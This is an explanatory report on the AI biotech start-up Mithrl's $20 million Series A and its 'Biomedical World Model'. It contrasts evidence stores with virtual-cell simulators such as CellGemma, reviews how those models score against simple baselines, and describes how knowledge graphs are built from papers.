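# Mithrl's $20 million funding round and its biomedical world model

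## The September 2026 funding round and the company behind it

Mithrl is a San Francisco company that sells artificial intelligence (AI) software to pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies. Their scientists use it to analyse laboratory data, compare the results with published research and decide what to test next. Mithrl has no medicines of its own in development, according to *Mithrl*, a profile in the trade publication The Pharma Letter. On 15 September 2026 it announced a $20 million Series A, usually a start-up's first large funding round after seed money. Mithrl plans to spend much of the money on expanding the use of its Biomedical World Model, its name for a structured body of biomedical evidence that AI models draw on to answer questions. Mithrl is not Mithril Medicine, which Anthropic acquired in October 2026.

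### The terms of the round

Vivek Adarsh, Mithrl's chief executive, told Axios about the round. Axios's *Mithrl raises $20M Series A for biopharma AI infrastructure* (Breymeyer, 2026) describes the company's bet that drugmakers need AI that can work across their existing scientific systems and data. The venture capital firm Obvious Ventures led the round. Headline, AGI House and several pharmaceutical executives, whom Mithrl has not named, also took part. Most of the other public details come from Simplify, a job site whose company profile, *Mithrl*, reprints trade reports on the deal.

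Mithrl plans to hire engineers and salespeople, install its software at more customers and finish releasing Mithrl-1, the second generation of its platform. It also wants to extend its work across cancer, diabetes and other metabolic diseases, and heart disease. Accounts of Mithrl-1's release differ by a few days. A DevCuration article of 16 September described the platform as already open for early access, with the Biomedical World Model to follow a week after the funding news. Simplify's summary says early access began the following Monday, 21 September, which is probably when customers could first use the platform.

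Mithrl did not disclose its valuation, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of the company investors received for their $20 million. It also did not disclose the other deal terms, its security certifications or the detailed methods behind its performance figures. The company said it had deployments at top-10 pharmaceutical companies, biotechs with drugs in clinical trials and genomics companies, but did not name any of them.

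Ganesh (2026), in *Biological Awareness*, an essay from June, had already listed Johnson & Johnson and Roche among Mithrl's partners. Rohan Ganesh is a partner at Obvious and led its investment in Mithrl, according to Obvious' *Rohan Ganesh*, so he was in a position to know but also had an interest in the company's success. He did not describe what either drugmaker uses the software for, or how widely. In April, Mithrl's *The Scientific Decision Engine built for enterprise R&D* included praise from a director at Aurion Biotech. The best-documented relationship is with Elephas Biosciences, a Wisconsin company that keeps fragments of patients' tumours alive outside the body and measures how their immune signals change under treatment. Elephas (2026) announced a scientific collaboration with Mithrl and a joint poster, on responses to a common class of immunotherapy, at the American Association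 for Cancer Research meeting that month. The poster and the testimonial show that somebody has used the product, but they give little idea of how much drug companies pay for it.

Adarsh expects the new money to last roughly 24 to 28 months, which would take the company to between September 2028 and January 2029. Spread evenly, $20 million is $0.83 million a month over 24 months or $0.71 million a month over 28. Mithrl could also spend any revenue and remaining seed money.

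That is $8.6 million to $10 million a year. Ganesh puts the full cost of employing a chemist in the United States at about $250,000 a year. At that rate, the money would pay for 34 to 40 people if none went to computing, and experienced software engineers in San Francisco often cost more. Built In's *Mithrl*, an undated company listing, gives a staff of 12. Mithrl could therefore hire many more people, but probably not enough to place a resident team at every large drugmaker that might want one.

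### What a drug program involves, and where analysis slows it

A drug program is a company's work on one possible medicine, from the first biological idea to approval or abandonment. It normally starts with a target, a molecule in the body whose activity seems to drive a disease. For example, the protein PCSK9 reduces the liver's ability to clear cholesterol from the blood, and several drugs now lower cholesterol by blocking it. The company's scientists then look for a compound or an antibody that acts on the target, and make and test variants until one is potent, stable and selective enough to go further. Preclinical tests in cells and animals follow, mainly to find out whether the candidate is safe enough to give to a person.

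In the United States, the company then files an Investigational New Drug application (IND), which must take effect before human testing can begin. The Food and Drug Administration has 30 days to object. Phase 1 trials mostly test safety and dose in small groups, Phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works in patients, and Phase 3 trials test it in larger groups, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. The company applies for approval only after these trials.

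Discovery and preclinical testing take six years on average, according to Axios (2024). Mithrl wants to shorten that, and in *From Insight to Impact*, Adarsh (2026) set the company the mission of getting from idea to IND "50% faster". On a generous reading, that means half the time, which would save three years. Clinical trials would still take as long as before, and by Adarsh's own figure, 90% of the candidates that enter them fail. A drug company gains something from getting a poor candidate to trial sooner, but much more from choosing a better one.

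A program that began on the day of the announcement and took three years to reach its IND would get there in September 2029, months after the new money is due to run out. Investors deciding whether to fund Mithrl again will therefore have to rely on earlier signs of progress.

Much of the early research in a program compares diseased cells with healthy ones, or treated cells with untreated ones. A large part of what this research produces is omics data, which are measurements of thousands of genes, proteins or other molecules in a sample at once. The omics fields include genomics (DNA), transcriptomics (RNA), proteomics (proteins) and metabolomics (the small molecules that cells make and use up). Mithrl began with RNA sequencing, which counts RNA molecules to show how active each gene is in a sample or a single cell.

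The sequencing machine outputs millions of short stretches of sequence, called raw reads. To get those counts, an analyst has to discard the poor reads, match the rest to genes and count them. The analyst must then correct for differences between samples and test which of some 20,000 genes really changed. To work out what the changes mean, the analyst turns to databases and the research literature.

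All this takes programming and statistics, which the biologist who designed the experiment often knows little about. The data go to a computational team with other work waiting, and a follow-up question can mean another wait. According to The Pharma Letter, these teams are chronically understaffed for the volume of data they receive, so interpretation now limits the pace of discovery more than measurement does. The software can add to the delay. Founder Lodge's *Mithrl*, a directory entry from the time of the seed round, describes analysis pipelines that laboratories spend weeks coding and cannot reuse for the next experiment.

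Adarsh puts the average wait between experiments at 60 days, but he gives no source for the number and does not break it down. Some of any such wait goes on growing cells, ordering materials and running instruments, which faster analysis does not speed up. The time a laboratory could save therefore depends on how much of its wait is due to analysis, and a prospective customer would do well to measure that before buying.

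### From sequencing workflows to Mithrl-1

Adarsh founded Mithrl in 2023 with Shara Balakrishnan, the chief technology officer. Both have doctorates, and Mithrl describes Balakrishnan as a biologist. They say they had run into the problem themselves as scientists before starting the company.

In November 2024 they raised a $4 million seed round led by Bonfire Ventures, which invests in business software. With the Series A, they have raised at least $24 million. At the time of the seed round, the product focused on analyzing RNA sequencing data. A biologist could ask for an analysis in ordinary language, and the software would build and run the workflow without the biologist writing any code. In the announcement, Mithrl (2024) said that users could inspect the code, the method and each transformation of the data. It already described the system as "agentic", meaning that it relied on AI agents,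 which are language models that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as code and databases.

At that point Mithrl was selling its software as a way to save labour, telling customers that one expert could do the work of five, at a saving of up to $100,000 a month. By April 2026 Adarsh was stressing that customers were not replacing their bioinformaticians, the specialists who analyse this kind of data. The company's long-term goal also changed. In 2024 it hoped to cut the time to a drug's approval, including trials, to a few years. The later target covers only the time up to the IND, which is closer to what software for laboratory research can influence.

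Mithrl changed the product's name more than once. In an undated job advert, probably from between the two rounds, it called the product the "first commercially available AI Co-Scientist" and claimed that revenue had grown twelvefold in a year. The advert gave no revenue figure, and the starting amount may have been very small. By March 2026 Mithrl was showing a "Scientific Decision Engine" to managers of shared research laboratories at a conference in Pittsburgh, and on 14 April it relaunched the company under that description.

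Adarsh attributed the relaunch to how customers had used the software. They had first wanted faster analysis, and some later filed patents on what they found. The engine was called Eos for a while, and Mithrl's *Eos is the Scientific Decision Engine for enterprise R&D teams* offered it together with the time of the company's own engineers and computational biologists.

The September announcement led with two new names, the Biomedical World Model and Mithrl-1. Mithrl-1 runs inside the customer's computing environment. It combines published research with the customer's private data and sends questions to the customer's choice of frontier models, the strongest general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The company says every hypothesis comes with supporting evidence, a record of its sources and a confidence score.

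Several of these parts existed before they had their current names. The agents date from 2024. In April, Adarsh credited customers' discoveries to a "proprietary knowledge graph", a database of entities such as genes and diseases joined by typed relations. In June, Ganesh described software that ran more than 150 sub-agents on top of several kinds of model. Mithrl has published too little about its internals for outsiders to tell how much of the Biomedical World Model was new in September and how much was the April product renamed. It is also unclear from the name what kind of system it is, because machine-learning researchers use "world model" for something more specific.

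### Why Obvious invested

Obvious (2026) announced its fifth main fund in January, at $360,360,360, and named AI for biology as one of its themes. The firm was an early investor in Recursion and Dyno Therapeutics, two companies that applied machine learning to drug research before the current wave. The theme responds to a long decline in the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, known as Eroom's Law (Moore's Law spelled backwards). Ganesh expects AI to reverse that decline.

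Ganesh's case for a company like Mithrl starts with the claim that performance in biology usually depends on experimental data made for the task. Larger models trained on more data win only occasionally in biology, he argues, whereas in language they have tended to win. He cites Inductive Bio, another Obvious investment, which came first among more than 370 entries in a contest to predict how drug-like molecules behave in the body. He credits the win to chemistry data that a group of biotech companies had pooled. If small specialists can beat much larger companies this way, the best model will vary by task and no single model will dominate drug discovery. A drug company then needs something to pick the right model for each job and give it the right background, which Ganesh thinks Mithrl can do.

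He also guesses that none of the twenty largest pharmaceutical companies will be "AI-native" within five years and that they will need outside help to use the models. He expects their suppliers to blur the line between selling software and selling services.

The contest result is decent evidence that specialised data can still beat scale on a well-defined prediction task. It is much weaker evidence about who will own the layer that chooses among models. Drugmakers could build that layer themselves, and so could the companies that make the frontier models, which is why Simplify lists OpenAI, Google and in-house pharmaceutical teams as threats to Mithrl. DevCuration raised a separate risk on the services side in September: if every installation needs custom work, Mithrl may end up with a series of consulting projects, each about as expensive as the last. With perhaps 40 employees, the company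 would soon be strained by that work.

### Other financings of 2026

The round was typical in size for the field. DevCuration counted 16 healthcare AI rounds in the 30 days around the announcement, totaling $326.4 million, an average of $20.4 million.

The very large sums went to companies that design drugs or run laboratories. Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-design company, raised $2.1 billion in May, about a hundred times as much as Mithrl, in a round led by Thrive Capital. According to Giani (2026), in *The Oncology Advantage*, the money is meant to expand the company's design software and move its own drug programs towards human trials. In October, OpenAI's former head of science, Kevin Weil, raised $215 million for his new company, Warp Sciences, to build an automated American laboratory for chemistry that drugmakers now send to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil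 launches Warp Sciences with $215M*).

Rivercell, in Paris, is much closer to Mithrl in size. It raised €22 million (about $25 million) in seed money in October. *Rivercell raises $25M seed to build an AI world model* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company aims to build a world model of the cell. Mithrl describes its own aim in nearly the same words, but the two companies plan to spend their money very differently. Rivercell plans to film living cells as drugs and genetic changes act on them, and to train a model that predicts the response. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Rivercell's €22M Bet* (2026), the money will go on a larger laboratory, its data platform and the modelling that depends on both. Mithrl's plans include no laboratory. It relies on evidence that other people have produced, which is cheaper at first but easier for a competitor to assemble.

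Companies that sell software to pharmaceutical research teams mostly raised about as much as Mithrl or less. Converge Bio raised $25 million in January (SiliconANGLE, *Converge Bio raises $25M to accelerate drug discovery using generative AI solutions*, 2026), and Helical raised $10 million in April (SiliconANGLE, *Helical raises $10M to bridge the gap*, 2026). Perceptic came out of stealth in May with $12 million in funding (Kahn, *Perceptic, a startup automating drug discovery end-to-end for Big Pharma*, 2026).

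These amounts don't help much in estimating what investors think Mithrl is worth. Astromech, which wants to forecast how genomes and populations change, also raised $20 million in 2026, and it did disclose a valuation, which was $3.8 billion according to The Next Web's *Astromech raised $20mn at $3.8bn to forecast how biology breaks*. At that valuation, $20 million buys about 0.5% of the company. Warp's investors put in roughly ten times as much at a valuation of $865 million and got about a quarter of the company.

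## What a biomedical world model is, and which kind a question needs

In machine learning, a world model is a function, s' = f(s, a), that predicts a system's next state s' from its current state s and an action a. In a driving game, s could be the picture on the screen, a could be a turn of the wheel, and s' would be the picture a moment later. A program with a good world model can use it to try out many actions before taking any of them for real.

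Kenneth Craik, a psychologist at Cambridge, suggested in 1943 that people plan by running a small-scale model of reality in their heads. The term "world model" spread in machine learning after 2018, when David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber published *World Models*. They trained a program to dodge fireballs inside a learned simulation of a video game, and the program then played the real game well.

A virtual cell is a learned model that predicts how a cell will respond to a drug, a genetic change or another intervention. One such model, *OCOO-T* (2026), matches the formula closely. The state is a list of numbers, one per gene, giving each gene's activity in an untreated cell. The action is a perturbation, biologists' term for a deliberate disturbance. The next state is the same list after the perturbation. The model also accounts for cell type, because different types respond differently, and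 for batch, because laboratory conditions shift the readings.

The match isn't perfect. Sequencing normally destroys the cell, so researchers can't measure the same cell before and after treatment and must compare groups of treated and untreated cells. Most virtual cells also predict only one change, from the untreated state to the state at a fixed time after treatment. Unlike a game-playing program's model, they can't be run forward step by step, so they can't simulate a course of treatment.

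### What biology companies mean by the phrase

Google DeepMind's CellGemma fits the strict definition well, although DeepMind calls it a foundation model, meaning one trained on broad data that others can adapt. DeepMind released it on 1 December 2026 to help researchers decide which cancer treatments to investigate first (Azizi and Barral, 2026, *CellGemma*). The user enters a list of a cell's 1,000 most active genes and a description of the intervention, which for a drug includes its name, chemical structure and concentration. The model also accepts genetic changes, cytokines (signalling proteins of the immune system) and treatments recorded in patients' tumours.

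*Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026) explains how CellGemma predicts a cell's response to a drug. The input includes the average response across the whole dataset, and the model predicts only how a particular cell will differ from it. It outputs a ranked list of genes, each marked up or down, and a second, smaller network turns that list into amounts.

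Rivercell, the Paris start-up, also uses the term in the strict sense. Its planned model takes a starting state and a defined perturbation and predicts a measurable result. Filming the cells throughout and measuring their gene activity at the end could show how a response unfolds as well as how it ends. The model would then propose the experiment whose predicted outcome is most uncertain, and the laboratory would run it. As of late October, Rivercell had disclosed no dataset size, benchmark or launch date, according to Nexithon Technologies.

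Bioptimus, another French company, models tissue and patients. In December 2025 it unveiled M-Optimus as "a World Model for Biology". The company trained it on stained tissue slides, RNA sequencing, maps of gene activity across tissue, and clinical records from millions of patients (Bioptimus, 2025). Bioptimus wants the model to predict gene activity, responses to treatment and clinical outcomes.

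A model that predicts gene activity from a slide is filling in an unmeasured part of the present state, so no action is involved. Predicting a patient's response to a drug does involve an action, but the drug's effect is hard to learn from hospital records because doctors choose who gets which drug. A drug they reserve for the sickest patients can look harmful when it isn't. Bioptimus doesn't explain in its announcement how M-Optimus deals with this, and it gives no scores for the model. The benchmarks it cites are for H-Optimus-1, a separate model that reads tissue slides.

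Mithrl uses the term differently. Its Biomedical World Model consists of peer-reviewed research, partners' datasets and the customer's own data, according to reports that Simplify reprints. Nothing Mithrl has published describes a function that takes a cell's state and an intervention and returns a new state, so it is not a world model on the strict definition.

Mithrl's use of the term "world model" has some precedent. Around 1971, Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built a planning program called STRIPS, whose "world model" was a collection of logical statements about what was currently true, such as which room a box was in. Separate rules described how each action would change those statements. Mithrl's system, as the company describes it, resembles the collection of statements but lacks rules for how actions would change them.

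The frontier models that read Mithrl's evidence can still make predictions, such as that blocking one protein should lower another, which amounts to an informal f expressed in words. But the performance figures Mithrl released in September cover answer quality, amount of evidence, speed and computing use, and none measures whether predictions matched later experiments. Mithrl's agents could also use a virtual cell as a tool, though the company has not described one that does. It is clearer to call what Mithrl offers an evidence store and a virtual cell a simulator.

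### How a virtual cell learns and how researchers score it

Much of the training data comes from an experiment called Perturb-seq. Researchers give many cells a pool of CRISPR guides, molecules that steer a gene-editing tool to chosen genes. Ideally, each cell receives a guide for one gene. Researchers later sequence each cell to see which guide it received and how active its genes are. To find the effect of disturbing a gene, they average gene activity across the cells that received its guide and subtract the average for untreated cells.

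*Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* introduced an early deep-learning model for this task and used two such screens. One covered 1,092 perturbations in a leukaemia cell line and the other 1,543 in a retinal cell line, with more than 170,000 cells in each. GEARS was trained without some of the genes and then predicted what disturbing them would do.

Newer models learn from far more cells. State, from the non-profit Arc Institute in California, has two parts. The first used 167 million cells to learn what cells look like, without regard to any intervention. The second used more than 100 million perturbed cells in 70 cell lines to learn how cells change, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Arc Institute Virtual Cell AI* (2026).

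One common score, the Pearson delta, measures how well the predicted changes in gene expression correlate with the measured changes across genes. A score of 1 means the pattern is exactly right, and 0 means there is no correlation. The score ignores the overall size of the changes, so a model that predicts every change at half its true size still gets 1. Researchers therefore also measure the error, which is the distance between the predicted and measured values. A model can do well on one score and badly on the other, so a buyer who sees only one has reason to ask for the other.

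### Simple baselines and the 2025 finding

A score also needs a simple method to compare it with. For two perturbations at once, the obvious one is to add up their separate effects. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, write this additive baseline as

y(A and B) = y(A) + y(B) − y(control)

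where each y is the average activity of the genes, on a logarithmic scale, under the condition in brackets. The control is subtracted because both single measurements include it.

Suppose blocking gene A changes a disease marker by −1.0 and blocking gene B changes it by −0.5. The baseline adds the two effects and predicts −1.5 for blocking both. If the laboratory measures −1.4, the baseline is off by 0.1, and a model improves on it only by predicting a value between −1.5 and −1.3. On a base-2 log scale, the baseline predicts that the marker will fall to 35% of its normal level, and the measured level is 38%. Few drug programs would make a different decision because of that difference, and much of it could be noise.

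If the measured change were −3.0, the baseline would miss by 1.5 and a good model could be very useful. A company looking for a drug pair hopes to find combinations like that, but they are uncommon. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues examined 124 pairs of genes, with 1,000 measured genes for each pair, and found 5,035 surprises out of a possible 124,000, or about 4%. A pair's effect exceeded the sum of its genes' separate effects in only 0.6% of cases.

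Their test used data from an earlier experiment that had increased the activity of genes in leukaemia cells, singly and in pairs. Each model trained on all 100 single perturbations and 62 of the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. The researchers repeated this five times with different random splits. They tested five foundation models, including scGPT and Geneformer, and two other deep-learning models, one of them GEARS. All seven had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline, which used no data on pairs.

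The additive baseline cannot predict when a pair's effect will differ from the sum of its single-gene effects, so the researchers tested separately whether the deep models could. None did better at this than a baseline that always predicts no change. The models rarely predicted that a pair's effect would exceed the sum, and they were usually wrong when they did. For single genes whose perturbation was not in the training data, none consistently beat either a simple linear model or the average of the training perturbations.

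The average does well because many perturbations share much of their effect. Other groups have found much the same. *Systema* found that averages performed comparably to three established models on ten datasets. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, reached a similar result at Pfizer, which would have gained from a model that worked.

The 2025 finding calls for caution because it rests on four datasets, all from cell lines that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues describe as cancerous, and on models from the early years of the field. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a later review, cites newer benchmarks on which foundation models perform better and describes the question as open. It recommends choosing the score to suit the intended use. That seems right to me for a drug company too, because a team ranking compounds can tolerate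 errors in magnitude that would ruin a dose calculation.

### The Virtual Cell Challenge and the results of 2026

Arc Institute set up a public contest in 2025 to measure progress on new data. Its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes a dataset of about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells, in which the institute had reduced the activity of 300 genes, one at a time. According to BiopharmaTrend, entrants could train on 150 of these perturbations and practise on 50, and the final test used the other 100. More than 1,200 teams submitted results.

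Almost all the models did worse than the baseline on average error, the contest's strictest measure of size. The rules did not penalise this, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two scores, which measured whether a model picked out the right genes and whether it could tell one perturbation from another. One team showed that entrants could raise their score for telling perturbations apart just by making their predictions larger.

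The winners, from BioMap Research, combined a deep network with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data. They had found that "purely AI-based approaches did not consistently outperform statistical baselines" on two of the three scores. Turbine entered a regression model first described in 1970, which led the table for a while and finished 15th (*How did we get a regression model to the top*, 2025). Turbine still concluded that, with relevant data, a model can come close to the reproducibility of a laboratory experiment for some effects.

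The 2026 contest was harder because entrants had to predict the effects of turning down genes in six cell lines without having trained their models on perturbation data from those lines. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that they received only data on each line's untreated state and a list of genes, although they could train on any data they liked. This task is closer to what drug companies need, because many diseased cells are hard to grow and experiment on.

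Illumina (2026), which makes sequencing machines, won the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge with the help of its Billion Cell Atlas. The atlas records the effects of CRISPR changes in more than 200 cell lines, according to AiSeek's *Illumina’s BioInsight AI Lab wins the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026). DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the winning score was 0.4399 and that the top seven teams all drew on real experiments. The score combines six measures, so it is not a percentage of correct predictions. It also can't be used to measure how much the field improved on 2025, because Arc scored the entries under new rules.

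A year earlier, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had also found that experimental data is important. In their tests, training on earlier perturbations improved predictions, while training on large collections of untreated cells helped only a little. A drug company that wants a good simulator should therefore value its own perturbation experiments highly.

CellGemma, released twelve days after Illumina announced its win, is the best evidence so far that a single model can beat the average response across many kinds of intervention. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues trained it on more than 564 million cell profiles and refined it on 15,905 perturbations in 235 cell lines. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (2026) reports that it beat the average in all 32 test settings, each of which held back certain drugs, genes, cells or patients. The margin varied,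 as the Pearson delta scores below show.

| Test data, and what was new to the model | CellGemma | Average response |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tahoe: new drug and new cell line | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Norman: new pairs of genes, each gene seen before | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Tahoe: new drug | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| TISCH: patients' tumours from another study | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge: new gene | 0.16 | 0.11 |
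| L1000: new cell line | 0.15 | 0.13 |

CellGemma's highest score came in a test where the average alone scored 0.56, so its margin over the average is more informative than the score. Across all 32 settings, Wang and colleagues calculate that CellGemma recovers 49% of the achievable signal, compared with 33% for the average and 31% for the best earlier model with similarly broad coverage. CellGemma's 16-point gain over the average is about a quarter of the 67 points available.

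The 2025 finding therefore still describes most of the older models, but no longer the best one when it is compared with the average. The Norman data are the same gene pairs on which Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found addition so hard to beat, but the main CellGemma comparison includes only eight other methods and the average, not addition. A team that wants to predict drug or gene combinations should compare CellGemma with addition before relying on the model.

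Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even on the same data. *Lingshu-Cell* (2026), which presents a "cellular world model", reports a Pearson delta of 0.306 on the 2025 challenge's test set, nearly twice CellGemma's figure. The two teams may have trained on different perturbations or scored different genes, so the higher score does not show that Lingshu-Cell is the better model.

### One target question, two tools

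Suppose a company is considering GPNMB, a protein on the surface of some tumour cells, as a target in thyroid cancer. It plans to use CAR T cells, immune cells engineered to kill cells that carry a chosen surface molecule. Some thyroid tumours carry too little GPNMB for the treatment to work. The company wants to know whether the target is still worth pursuing, and whether a drug could raise the amount of GPNMB on those tumours.

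A good evidence store would return what people have already measured. That should include the 2018 failure of glembatumumab vedotin, an antibody-based drug aimed at GPNMB, in a breast cancer trial. It should also include studies of which healthy tissues carry the protein, since CAR T cells might attack those too. The store might also return a 2016 report by Rose and colleagues that drugs blocking a growth pathway called MAPK raised GPNMB in melanoma cells, which would be a promising lead, but from a different cancer. A scientist can open each source and check the cells, the dose and the method.

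The store cannot return the effect of a compound that nobody has tested. If a search finds nothing on a compound in thyroid cells, that may only be because nobody has tested it there.

A simulator can fill that gap with a prediction. DeepMind and the University of Pennsylvania asked CellGemma almost this question. They ran more than a million simulations, covering about 20,000 genes and 15,000 compounds, according to pharmaphorum's *Google lifts the lid on its CellGemma AI model* (2026). The simulations produced a shortlist of ways to raise GPNMB. The team then tested candidates absent from the training data and found compounds that increased GPNMB on the cell surface and helped CAR T cells kill the tumour cells. In one of the three cell lines, TPC-1, there was almost no added effect, according to PyTorchKR's *CellGemma* (2026).

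This is a success for the simulator, because reading the literature could not have ranked thousands of untested compounds. The team still needed the laboratory because CellGemma predicts RNA, and a cell can make more of a gene's RNA without putting more of the protein on its surface. The prediction also has no source to check, so the scientist has to judge it by the model's record on similar cells. CellGemma's training data lean heavily towards cancer lines and immune cells, so it is a poor guide to whether a compound would harm the heart or kidneys.

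For this program the company would want both tools. The simulator could cut 15,000 compounds to 50, and the evidence store could then remove those with known toxicity or a failed test in similar cells. The store can also supply the measured effects of two drugs given separately, which is all that the additive baseline requires. Other questions about a target divide more cleanly:

| Question | Tool to start with | Why |
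|---|---|---|
| Has anyone tested a drug against this target in people? | Evidence store | The answer is in a trial record |
| Which healthy tissues carry the target? | Evidence store | Researchers have measured many of them directly |
| What might an untested compound do in a common cancer cell line? | Simulator | No measurement exists, and the cells resemble the training data |
| What would blocking two genes do, if each has been blocked alone? | Evidence store, then simulator | The simulator has to beat the sum of the measured effects |
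| Will the drug help patients? | Neither is enough | Only a clinical trial can settle it |

The two kinds of system already overlap a little. CellGemma's input can include short statements from a knowledge graph, for example that one protein is functionally linked to another. A well-kept evidence store could therefore, in principle, supply input to a simulator.

A Mithrl customer that needs a simulator could add one fairly cheaply. CellGemma's licence permits commercial use, and the model needs about 18 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a single workstation card can provide. State's public weights are licensed only for noncommercial use. Before relying on either model, the customer could test it on a few dozen of its own past perturbation experiments, with the results withheld, to see whether it predicts them better than the average response does and, for combinations, better than the sum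 of the individual effects.

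## Turning papers and datasets into traceable evidence

Mithrl's evidence base includes published research, public datasets, and data from partners and customers, according to a trade report that Simplify reprints. The company promises supporting evidence, a confidence score and provenance (a record of where a statement came from and how it was produced) for every hypothesis. On its website, Mithrl also offers to map customers' results to known pathways and published papers.

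Mithrl has not published the size of its knowledge graphs, how it builds them or how it calculates the score, but several research groups have documented their own graphs, and anyone who builds one has to solve much the same problems. Each entity in the graph is a node, and each relation is an edge. For example, "Trametinib blocks MEK" is an edge from a cancer drug to a protein. Most of the work goes into making sure a scientist can trace each edge to an experiment and see what that experiment found.

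### Choosing sources and extracting statements

A builder can start from the papers themselves or from databases that experts compile by hand. The databases are more accurate but cover much less. Pathway Commons combines 22 of these databases, yet its creators estimated that it covers only 1–3% of the available literature, according to *Automated assembly of molecular mechanisms at scale* (Bachman, Gyori and Sorger, 2023).

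OptimusKG, an open graph from Harvard and its partners, relies mostly on databases. *Unifying biomedical knowledge in a modern multimodal graph* (Vittor, Noori and colleagues, 2026) reports 190,939 nodes and 21.8 million edges, linking genes, drugs, diseases, tissues and environmental exposures. The developers keep an unaltered copy of every source file and the output of every processing step, so a user who finds an odd edge can trace it to the step that introduced it.

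A graph's size is a poor guide to how much evidence it holds. *Open Biomedical Knowledge Graphs at Scale* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) describes a store that merges 22 graphs and has 328 million nodes and 1.44 billion edges. The store includes 295,000 computer-generated patients, which are useful for testing software but are not evidence about any disease.

A program has to read papers to get information that the databases lack. Suppose a paper contains this sentence: "Trametinib (10 nM, 24 h) raised GPNMB RNA threefold in A375 cells." I invented this example, but it resembles what Rose and colleagues found in melanoma cells. The program has to identify the drug and the gene, and record which acted on which and in what direction. It also has to distinguish a result from a plan, since "we tested whether trametinib raises GPNMB" contains nearly the same words.

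Bachman and colleagues did this on a large scale with INDRA, a system from Harvard Medical School. They ran six reading programs over 567,507 articles, which produced about 5.9 million raw statements, and added about 730,000 from databases. Removing hypotheses, statements with unidentifiable names and other unsuitable material left 2.9 million, and merging duplicates reduced these to about 900,000. They had the full text of only about a third of the articles. For the rest they had abstracts, which often leave out details such as the dose.

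Those programs made many mistakes. *Humans and machines in biomedical knowledge curation* reports that in 2019, Hoyt and colleagues checked 2,989 statements that two of the programs had extracted. Only 30.7% were correct in every detail, 48.6% needed correction and 20.7% were beyond repair. The most common error was identifying the wrong entity. The programs also sometimes swapped subject and object or missed a "not".

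Many builders now use language models instead. *A retrieval-augmented knowledge mining method with deep thinking LLMs for biomedical research* describes a graph of 94,962 nodes and 290,403 relations that researchers extracted with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that is now old. Current frontier models read papers far better than the programs Hoyt and colleagues checked. But a model's error rate depends on the type of paper and on how strict the checker is, so a buyer needs an error rate measured on its own documents. If a scientist checks 200 randomly chosen statements and finds 180 correct, the true share of correct statements is probably between 85% and 93%.

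Vittor and colleagues checked their finished graph with PaperQA3, an AI agent that searches the literature. It found support for 70.0% of the edges they sampled. It also found support for 16.6% of edges they knew to be false, so some of the support for the real ones must be spurious too. If the agent never missed genuine support, and was fooled equally often by every edge that lacked it, the share t with genuine support would satisfy

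t + 0.166 × (1 − t) = 0.70

which gives t = 64%. The other edges aren't necessarily wrong. Edges without support came mostly from large genomic experiments, and some of those links may be real but not yet discussed in any paper.

### Names, relations and context

Next, the program matches each name to a standard identifier. The hormone-like molecule prostaglandin E2, for example, is CHEBI:15551 in one chemical database and has different identifiers in others, so INDRA keeps a list of equivalents. For the invented sentence, the program has to identify GPNMB and osteoactivin as the same protein, or it will split the evidence between two nodes.

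Names with several meanings are harder to handle. "ER" can mean oestrogen receptor, endoplasmic reticulum (a structure inside the cell) or emergency room. Several of INDRA's reading programs always assigned the same meaning to such a name, so Bachman and colleagues added models that use the surrounding text to select one. Even after these corrections, 38% of statements contained a name that INDRA could not match to anything, and the researchers discarded those statements. They probably lost little, because the most common unmatched names were vague words such as "cytokine" and "growth".

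The type of relation needs as much care as the names. "Raises the RNA of", "raises the amount of protein" and "raises the activity of" are different findings, and a graph that stores them all as "upregulates" has lost the difference for good. A careful record of the invented sentence would look like this:

| Field | Stored value |
|---|---|
| Subject | Trametinib |
| Relation | Raises the amount of RNA |
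| Object | GPNMB |
| Size of effect | Threefold |
| Species and cells | Human, A375 melanoma line |
| Dose and time | 10 nM, 24 hours |
| Assay | RNA sequencing |
| Status | Measured |
| Source | Paper's identifier and the exact sentence |
| Dataset | Accession number of the deposited data |
| Extraction | Model, version and date |

The sentence does not name the species, assay or dataset, so the program has to find them in the methods section. This is a good reason to pay for full text.

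Storing all this is no longer difficult. *Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph* (2026) describes two established standards. PROV records who asserted a statement, from what source and through what activity. RDF-star lets a database attach provenance, confidence and context directly to a single claim. A supplier that cannot show these details for a claim has probably not collected them.

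### Measured and inferred results

A rise in a gene's RNA does not prove that its protein has become more active. Cells use RNA as the template for making protein, but a cell can make more RNA without making much more protein, or can break the extra protein down. Many proteins also stay inactive until another molecule switches them on. For example, MEK activates a protein called ERK by attaching phosphate to it, so ERK's activity can rise sharply while its RNA stays the same.

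The hypothetical experiment therefore supports a claim about GPNMB's RNA but provides only suggestive evidence about the protein. The company needs more evidence for CAR T treatment, which requires the protein to be on the cell surface. A graph can store "trametinib may raise GPNMB on the surface" as an inference, as long as it keeps the inference separate from the measurement and links the two.

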